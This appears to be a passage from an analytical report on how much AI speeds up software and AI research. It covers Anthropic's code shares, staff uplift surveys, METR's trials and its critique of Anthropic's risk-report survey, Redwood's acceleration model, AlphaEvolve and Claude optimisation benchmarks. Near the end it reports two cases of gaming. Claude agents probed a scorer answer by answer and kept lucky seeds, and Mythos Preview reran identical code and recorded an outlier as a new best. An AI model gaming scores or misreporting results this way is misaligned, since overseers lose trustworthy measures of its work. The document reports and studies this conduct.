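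High shares are also hard to compare because a small difference between them can mean a large change in the ratio of AI-written lines to other lines. The ratio is four to one at 80%, nine to one at 90% and nineteen to one at 95%. The closer the share gets to 100%, the more the ratio depends on how accurately the company has classified the few remaining lines.

### Checking the share against output per engineer

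Anthropic also publishes figures on code merged per engineer, which allow a rough cross-check. According to the June report, lines merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. They began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when models began to work on their own for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

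The opening of the same report instead gives the baseline as the whole period from 2021 to 2025. If that period includes 2025, the increase cannot be exactly eightfold against both baselines. For example, if output in 2025 had been double the earlier level, the five-year average would be 1.2 times the 2024 figure, and eight times that average would be 9.6 times the output of 2024. The difference is small beside an eightfold rise. The checks below use 2024 because Anthropic used that year in its filing.

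If output is measured as a multiple of 2024, the code that Anthropic does not attribute to Claude is:

non-AI lines per engineer = output × (1 − AI share)

In 2024 almost every merged line was non-AI, so the starting value is about 1. For the second quarter of 2026 the formula gives 8 × 0.2 = 1.6. Each engineer was apparently responsible for 60% more non-AI code than in 2024, although Anthropic says engineers were by then mostly directing and reviewing Claude's work instead of typing.

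The footnote on attribution resolves most of this. If engineers typed half as much as in 2024, typed lines would make up 0.5 / 8, or about 6%, of merged code. The other 14 percentage points of the unattributed fifth would be auto-generated lines and unrecorded work by Claude. A gap of that size is plausible, and it would put Claude's real share between 80% and 94%.

The filing's figures are harder to reconcile. Europa Press quotes Anthropic as saying that the average daily volume of code contributed per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average. With a 90% AI share, non-AI lines come to 45 × 0.1 = 4.5 times the 2024 level. If engineers typed all of those lines by hand, they were writing more than four times as much by hand as before they had agents, and almost three times as much as in the previous quarter, an increase that nobody at Anthropic describes.

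One possible explanation is that AI's share may be well above 90%. When output is 45 times its 2024 level, each percentage point of share equals 45% of an engineer's 2024 output. Non-AI code would be back at its 2024 level if AI's share were 97.8% (1 − 1/45), which Anthropic could also have described as "over 90%". Auto-generated code could explain the rest of the discrepancy, since agents that build new services also trigger the programs that generate such code. The share also covers only September, while the volume covers the whole quarter.

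### Whether the filing measures something different

Anthropic's June figure is a share of lines merged to production, whereas its later filing refers to "contributions" to the company's code. A contribution could be a line or a whole change. If it is a whole change, the formula above doesn't apply, and a change with 2,000 lines would count the same as a change with two.

The output figures also differ. In June Anthropic described the "typical" engineer, which suggests a median, but in the filing it gave an average. A few people who run large fleets of agents can raise the average far above the median. If nine engineers each produce eight times their old output and the tenth produces a hundred times, the median is eight times and the average is about seventeen.

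The rise from 8 to 45 in one quarter, a factor of 5.6, could also reflect growth in output. Growth that fast seems plausible given how many changes Anthropic was merging. In an October post about its new system for storing code, Anthropic (2026) reported an average of about 2,500 merged changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day as of September.

The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) describes the post's chart of daily merges in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*. Weekday merges rose from around 1,000 at the start of the year to about 3,000 by late May, 6,000 to 8,000 in mid-July, more than 10,000 by mid-August and about 17,000 in early September. They peaked at 30,401 on 9 September. The 30,000 figure therefore seems to describe the peak, while the 2,500 for May is an average, so comparing the two exaggerates the growth.

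Still, rough monthly levels from the chart suggest that Anthropic merged four to five times as many changes per working day in the third quarter as in the second. Part of that increase came from hiring. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese report on Anthropic's study of its own workforce, says that the company tripled in size within a year. If the number of engineers grew steadily at the same rate, it rose by about a third each quarter, and the average engineer merged three to four times as many changes.

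That accounts for much of the 5.6. The rest could plausibly come from the average change containing roughly one and a half to two times as many lines as before, or from the switch from a typical engineer to an average one. The 8 and the 45 could therefore describe much the same kind of output a quarter apart, though probably not by exactly the same measure. The change in the code share is harder to interpret because there is no comparable record of how Anthropic attributed those contributions.

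The number of merges is also an imperfect measure, because Anthropic replaced its code review system during the surge. Change requests in the new system, Antique, first appear on the chart in late May and had almost entirely replaced the old pull requests by mid-July. If Antique makes it easier to submit small changes, the number of merges could rise even if the amount of code stayed the same. The volume figure in the filing is some evidence against this, since it implies that changes grew larger on average.

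Rojas (2026), in *An AI lab's code merges jumped from 2,500 a day last spring*, attributes the increase to the work handed to Claude and says the size of the engineering team was not what changed. Rojas is probably right about Claude, because no plausible amount of hiring could multiply merges several times over in four months. But the company was hiring quickly, and totals that ignore this overstate the increase in merges per engineer.

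### Whether the same engineers produce more

When a company triples in size, its average output per engineer covers different people each quarter. If the new hires used agents more than existing staff, the average would rise even if nobody changed how they worked. To account for this, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) followed the same employees over time in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, and found that a person's output rose as they adopted new AI tools.

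A Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), reports that 192 engineers who had adopted agents were compared with 74 who had not, and that the adopters added much more code afterwards. Commits (saved sets of changes) per engineer reached 5.1 times the December 2025 level. This fits the June report reasonably well. If commits stayed the same size and the increase was complete by about mid-2026, an eightfold rise since 2024 would put December 2025 output at about 1.6 times the 2024 level. That matches Anthropic's description of a modest climb in 2025 and a steep one afterwards.

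The engineers chose when to start using agents, which Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Someone about to begin a project that needs a lot of new code has a good reason to adopt an agent that week, and would have written more code anyway. The comparison makes it likely that agents raise output, but it can't separate their effect from the effect of whatever led engineers to adopt them.

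The study found no difference in how often agents' code and people's code was later deleted or reverted. This is evidence against the idea that agents are filling the codebase with bad code that engineers then have to remove. It is weaker evidence that the code is good, because bad code can survive for a long time if nobody reads it, and people have little time to read code when merges multiply. Many of Anthropic's staff believed that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by May 2026, though Anthropic acknowledges that they did not all agree. Anthropic also calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

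### What outsiders can see

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their main codebases private, so outsiders cannot independently count how many lines AI wrote. Outsiders can examine only public code, most of it on GitHub, the website where much of the world's software is developed.

According to the June report, GitHub handled about one billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, roughly fourteen times the earlier rate. In a separate study of Claude Code users, Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Both trends make the surge inside Anthropic more credible, since outsiders could observe similar growth on GitHub, but neither shows whether Claude's share of Anthropic's own code is 80% or 95%.

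Counts of code written with a single tool are much lower. ZenML's *Building Claude Code*, a summary of a talk by Cherny, credits Claude Code with 4% of all public commits. This is consistent with the higher figures from inside Anthropic because it covers one tool across all kinds of programmers, including many who never use AI, and because an outside count can only find commits that carry some trace of the tool.

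A study in *Science* in January 2026 used a classifier, a program trained to distinguish AI-written code from human code, so it relied on neither such traces nor companies' statements about themselves. Nolan reported that the study found AI had written about 29% of the Python functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program in the Python programming language) on GitHub in the United States, and a smaller share in other countries.

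It does depend on the classifier's error rates. If m is the share of functions that the classifier flags, t the fraction of AI functions it catches and f the fraction of human functions it flags by mistake, the true share is:

p = (m − f) / (t − f)

Suppose a hypothetical classifier flags 29% of functions and catches 90% of those written by AI. The true share of AI-written functions is about 28% if the classifier wrongly flags 5% of human-written functions, and about 24% if it wrongly flags 10%. Researchers can correct for these errors by measuring the error rates on code whose author they know, but the rates change as new models write in new styles and as programmers pick up habits from the models they use.

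Applying a classifier to the developers' own code would be a better test, but outsiders would need the code. They got some of it in 2026, when Claude Code's source code leaked. Readers could study how the program works and judge how well it was written, but they could not check Anthropic's figure of about 90% for Claude Code by reading the code, because source code doesn't show who wrote which line. Checking the figure would take the history of changes and the logs of the agents that made them. A classifier could produce an estimate, after retraining if it did not already cover the program's language. But even a perfect result would cover only Claude Code, a harness that does not contain the code that trains Claude.

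## What staff say about how much faster they work

Counts of code don't measure how long the same work would have taken without AI. Anthropic has tried to find out by asking its own engineers and researchers. In August 2025 they reported an average productivity gain of 50%, and in March 2026 the median answer among research staff was about four times as much output. Both figures are estimates of uplift, which is how much more work a person gets done with AI than without it. To give one, every respondent has to imagine how much they would have done without AI.

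### The August 2025 study

Anthropic collected 68 of its 132 responses by posting in its internal Slack channels and the other 64 by directly messaging 207 people in 20 teams. The researchers then interviewed the first 53 people who replied, and analysed 200,000 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from February and August. The most capable models available at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

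On average, staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier, with a 20% gain in productivity. About one in seven said Claude had more than doubled their productivity.

The two pairs of averages allow a rough calculation. If u is the share of working time spent with Claude, and g is the output of an hour with Claude relative to an hour without it, then:

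productivity = (1 − u) + u × g

This gives g = 1.71 for the earlier year and 1.85 for August 2025, so an hour with Claude had become only slightly more productive. Most of the reported improvement came from wider use, since the rise from 28% to 59% would have lifted the gain from 20% to 42% even if g had stayed at 1.71.

More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. Some may have taken this to mean work that needs no checking, and others work that needs only a light check. In interviews, engineers said they handed over tasks that were dull, low-stakes or easy to verify, and kept design decisions and strategy. Fully delegating a fifth of a job frees enough time to raise output by 25%, so anyone in this group who reported a 50% gain must have got the rest from work they did alongside Claude.

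The transcripts are consistent with this. Between February and August, the average length of Claude's longest run of actions without human input in a session rose from about 10 actions to 21, while the average number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Some of the use was close to model-building. The pre-training team used Claude Code mostly to build new features, much of which involved running extra experiments. But the transcripts can't be used to confirm a 50% gain, because Anthropic sampled them in a way that shows only how the mix of tasks changed.

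To support the survey answers, Anthropic cites a 67% rise in merged pull requests per engineer per day when its engineering organisation adopted Claude Code. That rise is similar in size to the gain staff reported, though merges are only a rough measure of output. Anthropic also lists reasons to distrust the answers: they were not anonymous, all the respondents worked for the company that makes Claude, people with strong opinions about Claude were more likely to reply, and respondents relied on memory to compare their work with the previous year's.

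### The fourfold estimate

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger, then-unannounced model. Section 2.3.5 of the system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, describes the method. According to Anthropic's paraphrase of the question, staff estimated how much output they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI models, "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". The median answer was around four times as much.

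Anthropic had first published the result in April, in the Mythos Preview system card, as a geometric mean "on the order of 4×", and said that the answers varied widely. A geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n answers, which limits the effect of a few very high ones. The median also limits their effect, so a handful of very high answers did not produce the fourfold figure.

In a smaller survey about the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, respondents estimated gains of 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice the output. Some of the increase from two to four times the output could be real, because Mythos Preview was a large improvement. But only 16 people answered the first survey, so its median could have been very different if other colleagues had responded.

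Anthropic became more cautious about the figure over time. In April it said that it took the result seriously and that the result matched its own experience of the model. In June it said it expected the true uplift in March to have been "somewhat lower", but did not give a number. It explained that many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or about what the question meant, and that METR had shown that developers can overestimate their gains. It still found it plausible that many of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster.

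### Why the answers tend to run high

In the August study, staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without Claude. Much of it was optional, such as interactive dashboards and documentation. Such work can make a speedup look very large, because it would have taken a person a long time to do by hand, but nobody would have spent that time on it.

Honest estimates of how much AI speeds up the same work can differ widely, as a hypothetical week shows. Without AI, a researcher would spend all 40 hours on one experiment. With AI, the experiment takes 30 hours, and the researcher spends the other 10 building a dashboard and tidying old code, which would have taken 80 hours by hand. All of this work would have taken 120 hours without AI, so the researcher can truthfully report a threefold speedup, although the experiment itself went only 1.33 times as fast. If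 the dashboard and tidying are worth as much to the project as 16 hours of ordinary work, the week produced 56 hours' worth of value instead of 40, or 1.4 times as much.

The March poll reduces this problem because its question was restricted to projects that would have gone ahead anyway. Some of the problem remains, because a researcher can still make dozens of extra charts or run dozens of marginal experiments within such a project.

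METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders, between February and April 2026 to compare AI's effect on the speed of their work with its effect on the value. The median estimate was that AI made their tasks three times as fast. METR asked about value in three ways: how long equally valuable work would have taken them without AI, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would still have produced without it. The median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

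METR designed the first and third of these questions so that their answers would nearly match after taking the reciprocal of one, but the answers differed. Respondents seem to have a general sense that AI helps a lot and to turn it into a number on the spot.

METR looked closely at the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both were overstating the change. It was suspicious of two other claims because the descriptions did not match what it knew of AI agents. One respondent appeared to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought this increased quantity more than value. It had too little information to judge the remaining two.

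METR's employees reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. They knew of METR's earlier findings that people can overestimate these gains, and METR leans weakly towards thinking this made their answers more realistic. They may instead have overcorrected, or AI may help less with the work they do.

Memory is another likely source of error. People remember an agent finishing a week's work in an afternoon more easily than they remember spending several mornings fixing an agent's mistakes. When Mythos Preview was new inside Anthropic, staff claimed several times that it had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had first appeared, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Staff also answered the March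 poll early in their use of the model, so similar first impressions could have influenced their answers.

Extra output can also be worthless, so counting experiments can overstate productivity. While optimising some code, Mythos Preview ran about 160 additional experiments, most of which repeated identical code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded one outlier as a new best.

Every year it gets harder to imagine how fast someone would work without AI. METR's respondents had been programming with AI for 19 months on average. Several Anthropic staff said in the August interviews that their coding skills were fading as they delegated more. If so, they would now work more slowly without AI than they did in 2023. Their speedup compared with working without AI today would then be larger than their actual speedup since 2023.

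| Survey | Respondents | Quantity estimated | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | Productivity with Claude | 1.5 times (average) |
| Anthropic, on Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | Productivity with the model | 2 times (median) |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 130 research staff | Output with Mythos Preview | About 4 times (median) |
| METR, February–April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Speed on tasks | 3 times (median) |
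| METR, February–April 2026 | The same 349 | Value of work | 1.4 to 2 times (medians) |

METR's survey shows that asking about speed rather than value can change the answer by half or more. It does not prove that Anthropic's fourfold figure is wrong, because its respondents did not have Mythos Preview and came from a convenience sample. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. METR recommends asking about value, and asking managers or researchers who study productivity instead of the people doing the work. Managers may have a broader view, although at an AI company they have much the same reasons for optimism as their staff.

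### The trial that tested self-estimates

METR's scepticism comes largely from an experiment it ran in early 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who brought 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When they could, most chose the code editor Cursor Pro or Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, Fortune reported.

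Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut a task that took 100 minutes without it to 76 minutes. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time to about 80 minutes. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, or 119 minutes for the same task. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown was uncertain, but a 20% saving was well outside the interval.

The slowdown is out of date, because METR measured it with tools that developers have long since replaced. The blogger Dubach calls the 39-point gap between belief and result the most important number in METR's paper. That is right for judging staff surveys, because the developers had just done the work and had no product to promote, yet still got the direction of the effect wrong.

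Anthropic replied to this finding in its August study. It said that the conditions that slowed the developers down, such as large codebases and a lot of unwritten background knowledge, closely match the tasks its own staff said they do not give to Claude. Its staff might therefore have gained because they had learned which tasks to delegate. This could reasonably explain a difference in actual speed, but it is a weaker defence of self-reports. METR allowed its developers to use AI but did not require it, so a developer who could tell that AI was slowing a task down could have stopped using it.

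The trial gives reason to doubt the fourfold figure in Anthropic's later survey, but it can't be used to calculate a better one. Developers in the trial underestimated their time with AI by a factor of about 1.5 (119 / 80). Dividing Anthropic's figure by 1.5 would give 2.7, but there is no good reason to expect the same factor to hold for different people, using agents instead of a code editor, when the real effect may be large and positive.

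### Why METR could not simply repeat it

METR began a larger follow-up later in 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Tasks now took 18% less time with AI for developers returning from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits.

These estimates are probably too low, because the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI were the most likely to be missing from the data. The experiment requires developers to do a random half of their tasks without AI, and as AI became more useful, a growing share of them refused to take part. Lower pay probably contributed, since METR (2026) offered $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial. Among the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because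 they did not want to do them without AI.

Agents also made speedups harder to measure. A developer may start one agent on a bug and another on a new feature, then review a third agent's work while the first two run. The time each task takes from start to finish is then a poor measure of how much of the developer's time it used.

METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that recent models speed developers up materially, and that this kind of trial had become unreliable. But it called its data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speedup had grown since early 2025, in a passage quoted in *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*.

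The follow-up weakens a common argument against Anthropic's surveys, that AI coding tools slow people down without their noticing. By 2026 that was probably false for most experienced developers. It is still doubtful whether people can judge how much faster they work, because nobody has since shown that they can tell a 1.5-fold gain from a fourfold one. METR notes that surveys have generally given higher figures than experiments, but that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later. Better tools could therefore explain some of the gap.

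### What a true fourfold uplift would imply

Anthropic's April statement alarmed some readers who thought AI was advancing quickly, but less quickly than the statement implied. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, takes the 4x figure literally and works out the consequences.

The post defines a strict version of uplift, "serial labor acceleration". It is the X at which Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping AI and having its technical staff work without AI at X times their normal speed in everything they do, including meetings and thinking. Hiring X times as many people would be worth much less, because large teams have to coordinate and some steps must be done in sequence. The claim that staff did last week's tasks X times faster with AI is also weaker, because AI influenced which tasks they chose.

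To get from faster staff to faster research, Redwood Research uses a simple production formula:

research progress = (labour speedup)^0.55 × (growth in computing power for experiments)^0.45

If staff work four times as fast with the same number of chips, research goes 4^0.55 ≈ 2.15 times as fast. The post attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better methods, which come from research, and one third to larger training runs, which faster staff do not speed up. Overall progress would then be 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.77 times as fast (the post gives 1.75).

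The estimated speedup depends heavily on the exponent for labour, and according to the post, 0.3 or 0.7 would also be somewhat plausible. With those values, a fourfold uplift would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.3 or 2.1.

The author said that believing even the 1.75 figure would shorten their median forecast for fully automated coding from four years to about 1.3, and for AI that matches people at AI research from five years to about 2.5. Most of that shift would come from learning that AI was already much more capable than the author had thought, rather than from expecting faster progress afterwards.

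The author thought a true fourfold uplift was very unlikely and guessed 1.55, or about 1.75 for research engineering alone. They expected well-informed Anthropic employees who had considered the matter in detail to put the figure nearer 1.5 than 4. These estimates rest on judgement and on conversations that outsiders cannot check, so they are hardly firmer evidence than the poll. But the author was estimating a precisely defined quantity, and the poll's respondents may not all have had the same quantity in mind.

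Anthropic agreed that a fourfold uplift for individuals does not make overall progress four times as fast. Research also needs computing power, because researchers have to test promising ideas at scale. Anthropic estimated that the observed uplift made overall progress less than twice as fast. A month before the poll, Amodei had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that coding models gave a total speedup of perhaps 15% to 20%.

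Anthropic and Redwood Research disagree sharply about how close Anthropic is to doubling the pace of progress, which the company treats as dramatic acceleration. Anthropic said this would take an uplift of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what it observed, while Redwood put the requirement at around 5.3-fold. Even with the labour exponent at 0.3, the post's formula gives only about 21-fold. Either Anthropic relies on a very different model of research, or it considers its survey figure too loose an indicator to use in such a formula. This matters for safety because, on Redwood's numbers, a company with a true fourfold uplift would be close to the threshold.

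The post asks Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it, and to say plainly if it considers the survey low-effort. It also asks for the company's own estimate of the uplift, precisely defined, and for the views of senior figures such as chief science officer Jared Kaplan. Ideally an outside organisation would run the survey, in the same form at every AI developer.

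Anthropic did some of this. It published more about the poll in the Opus 4.7 system card, which the post's author welcomed, and conceded in June that the fourfold figure was probably too high.

### Staff opinion as evidence that a model is safe

Anthropic has also used staff surveys to judge risk. In its February 2026 risk report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most tests of this ability had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher (an "L4" in Anthropic's grading) within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

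METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, released in May 2026, assesses that argument using material that Anthropic had not made public. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

METR rated the survey's answer options as a significant problem. The lowest probability a respondent could choose was "<50% chance", so sixteen people who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answers as sixteen who thought it was 45%. A company deciding whether a risk is very low needs to distinguish between these cases. METR also considered it a significant problem to rely so heavily on this kind of survey, because developers in its own trial had badly misjudged AI's effect on their work.

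METR rated the small sample as a minor issue, but it still matters because so few people can miss a minority view. If one in twenty of Anthropic's researchers believed that the model could replace a colleague, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 44% of the time.

The framing was another minor issue. In the title and first lines, Anthropic told respondents that the survey would help decide whether the model required ASL-4, a stricter level of safeguards in the company's safety policy. The table with the key question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". The likely bias was toward understating the model's abilities, because an enthusiastic answer would have suggested that the model was dangerous, and the wording indicated which result Anthropic expected. The productivity polls are likely biased in the opposite direction, since enthusiastic answers there flatter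 the product.

Five of the 16 initially chose a higher probability. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Nobody asked the other 11 whether their estimates were too low. Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but pointed out that following up only on the alarming answers can bias the results in one direction.

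METR objected to Anthropic's reasoning as well as to the survey. Anthropic had argued that a model posed little risk of this type if it could not fully automate research. METR said a model could still speed up AI progress enormously if it did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6. Its own tests supported it, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a risky field of research. For future surveys, METR recommended asking more people, wording the questions neutrally, and either offering an option such as "<1% chance" or letting respondents enter any percentage.

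The review was not fully independent. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR published two versions of the review. It listed the miscounted answer as a significant issue in the original but left it out of the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the risk report.

In its next survey, Anthropic asked 18 staff about Mythos Preview. One said that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with respondents, as they had the previous time, but it published them without doing so. The survey had been its main evidence before, but this time it relied mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling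 Officer, the executive in charge of its safety policy, who had talked to employees and observed how research was going. That is a broader basis for a decision than 18 answers, but it is harder for an outsider to examine, as Anthropic acknowledged.

The Opus 4.7 system card later included a longer survey about Mythos Preview, with separate questions about different kinds of work. According to the blogger Zvi's reading of the results in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, most respondents did not expect the model to fully replace an entry-level researcher within three months. They thought it would probably manage week-long tasks with a clear specification by then, and were almost evenly divided on whether it would manage ambiguous ones.

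## Single jobs whose result was measured

Some developers have named a single job and measured its result, for example how much faster a piece of code now runs. These measurements are more reliable than staff estimates, though the time a person would have needed is usually still an estimate.

### How AlphaEvolve searches for better code

AlphaEvolve is a Google agent that improves programs by trial and error. The company announced it on 14 May 2025 in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), and Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, a white paper dated two days later, explained how it works. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a scoring function that runs any version of the program and returns a number. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

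1. It picks one of the better programs found so far and puts it in a prompt, along with other past attempts and their scores.
2. A Gemini model proposes edits to the program.
3. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, and the scoring function tests the new version.
4. The new version and its score go into a database, which supplies the programs for the next round.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection, with the Gemini model providing the mutations and the scoring function determining which programs survive. Google used two models, a fast one to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce fewer, better ones. AlphaEvolve runs quick tests first and drops faulty programs early, so bad ideas use little computation. Gemini's parameters don't change, so only the code improves.

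### A faster kernel and a shorter training run

One of the programs Google gave AlphaEvolve is part of a kernel that multiplies matrices, or large grids of numbers, when training Gemini. The kernel splits each multiplication into smaller blocks, called tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on details of the chip. Engineers had either repeated the search for good settings whenever the shapes changed or written rules by hand for choosing them, which was slow and difficult.

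AlphaEvolve evolved a new rule for choosing the kernel's tile size, using running time on Google's own AI chips (TPUs) as the score. Google collected matrix shapes from real users of the kernel, gave AlphaEvolve half of them, and kept the other half to test whether the finished rule was also fast on shapes it had not been tuned for. A bad rule could slow the kernel but could not make its answers wrong, because the tile size does not change the underlying calculation.

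The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule had, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. Amdahl's law shows how much of the training time the kernel had been using. If p is the kernel's share of the original time, then:

(1 − p) + p/1.23 = 0.99

p = 0.01 / (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.05

The kernel took about 5% of training time, or between 3% and 8% if Google rounded the 1% to the nearest whole number. Speeding up the kernel could not have saved more than that share.

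A 1% saving is worth having for a company that trains models as large as Gemini, but it does little to speed up progress. The training stages of Olmo 3 took about 47 days, and 1% of that is 11 hours. Google would need 69 separate savings of 1% to halve its training time. Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve's gains for its own infrastructure and models as "moderate", and say that the feedback loops for improving the next version of AlphaEvolve take months.

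Google's accounts differ on how much human time AlphaEvolve saved. In the announcement, Google says AlphaEvolve replaced "weeks of expert effort" with days of automated experiments. In the white paper, it gives the human time as "several months of dedicated engineering effort". Google does not explain the difference or name an engineer as the source of either figure.

The "days" also cover only the automated search. The white paper credits two of its authors and nine other people with work on the kernel project, including leading, advising and reviewing, but does not say how long they spent. Setting up a search can take much longer than running it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months working out which constraints and scoring would guide it to valid solutions. The kernel search was probably simpler to set up, since its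 score was just a running time, but a fair comparison would still include the hours people spent.

Google also used AlphaEvolve to improve the rule that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. The company tested the new rule in a simulator on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, then put it into use. Measurements across the whole company confirmed the simulator's prediction, which is stronger evidence than a laboratory test. On average, the new rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing power, which would otherwise sit idle.

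### What Google has reported since

Google Cloud repeated the 23% and 1% figures when it promoted AlphaEvolve to customers in December 2025. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report published a year after the launch, describes the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. It also reports that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, instead of the months people would have needed. The report gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so the public evidence for AlphaEvolve's effect on training is still the 1% figure from 2025.

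Some of the larger gains in the 2026 report come from outside Google. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google's gain was 1%, likely in part because its specialists had already spent years removing waste from Gemini's training. Klarna's result may depend as much on the code it started with as on AlphaEvolve.

Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a similar system for writing kernels. It reports kernels that run 1.5 to 2 times as fast on production workloads, and a cut in development time "from weeks to hours". As with Google's kernel, the effect on a whole system depends on how much of its running time the kernels take up.

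### Anthropic's speed test

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same optimisation task before release. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

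Anthropic warns in a footnote that the 52-fold speedup "should not be read as a real-world training speedup", because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. A perfect rewrite could make a program 100 times as fast if it uses 1% of a chip's capacity, but only twice as fast if it already uses half. AlphaEvolve's 23% speedup was to a kernel that experts had already tuned and, unlike the 52-fold speedup, it shortened the training of a real commercial model.

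The test is much better for comparing models, since they all start from the same code. Mythos Preview's result is about 17 times Opus 4's, which is very strong evidence that Claude improved at this kind of work within a year.

The comparison with people is less complete. Anthropic does not say how many researchers tried the task, how long Mythos Preview took, or what a person could achieve in a week instead of a day. Its description of Claude as "superhuman" at optimising a clearly defined experiment is plausible, given the size of the gap, but the published human figure covers only the first few hours of work.

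Anthropic has also given human completion times for other research tasks. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post on the Mythos Preview system card, the model completed two of three AI research tasks that would each take a human expert more than 40 hours.

### Claude agents on a research problem

In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, described a project more open-ended than making code faster. Claude agents had to think of new ways to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker model that makes mistakes. Safety researchers study this problem because people may one day have to supervise models that are smarter than they are.

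The score was the share of a performance gap that a method closed:

share closed = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the student's score when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 80%, a method that brings the student to 75% has closed three quarters of the gap.

Two of the study's researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on a task that involved judging chatbot replies, and closed 23% of the gap. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then closed 97% of it within five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

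The human figure here comes from people who did the work, so it is better than an estimate. But the researchers and the agents worked under different conditions. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones and had the researchers' code to start from.

The 97% is probably also too high. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could find the correct ones by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. In an extreme case, an agent trained the same model with many random seeds (numbers that control the chance elements of training), kept the luckiest version and used it to train the next one. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*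 (2026), a summary of the project, says that the team detected and disqualified the entries that involved cheating.

Tests on new material are a better measure of the agents' methods. The best method closed 94% of the gap on a mathematics task and 47% on a coding task, about double the human result on coding. The second-best closed 75% on mathematics but made the coding results worse. The ideas therefore carried over beyond one dataset, but very unevenly.

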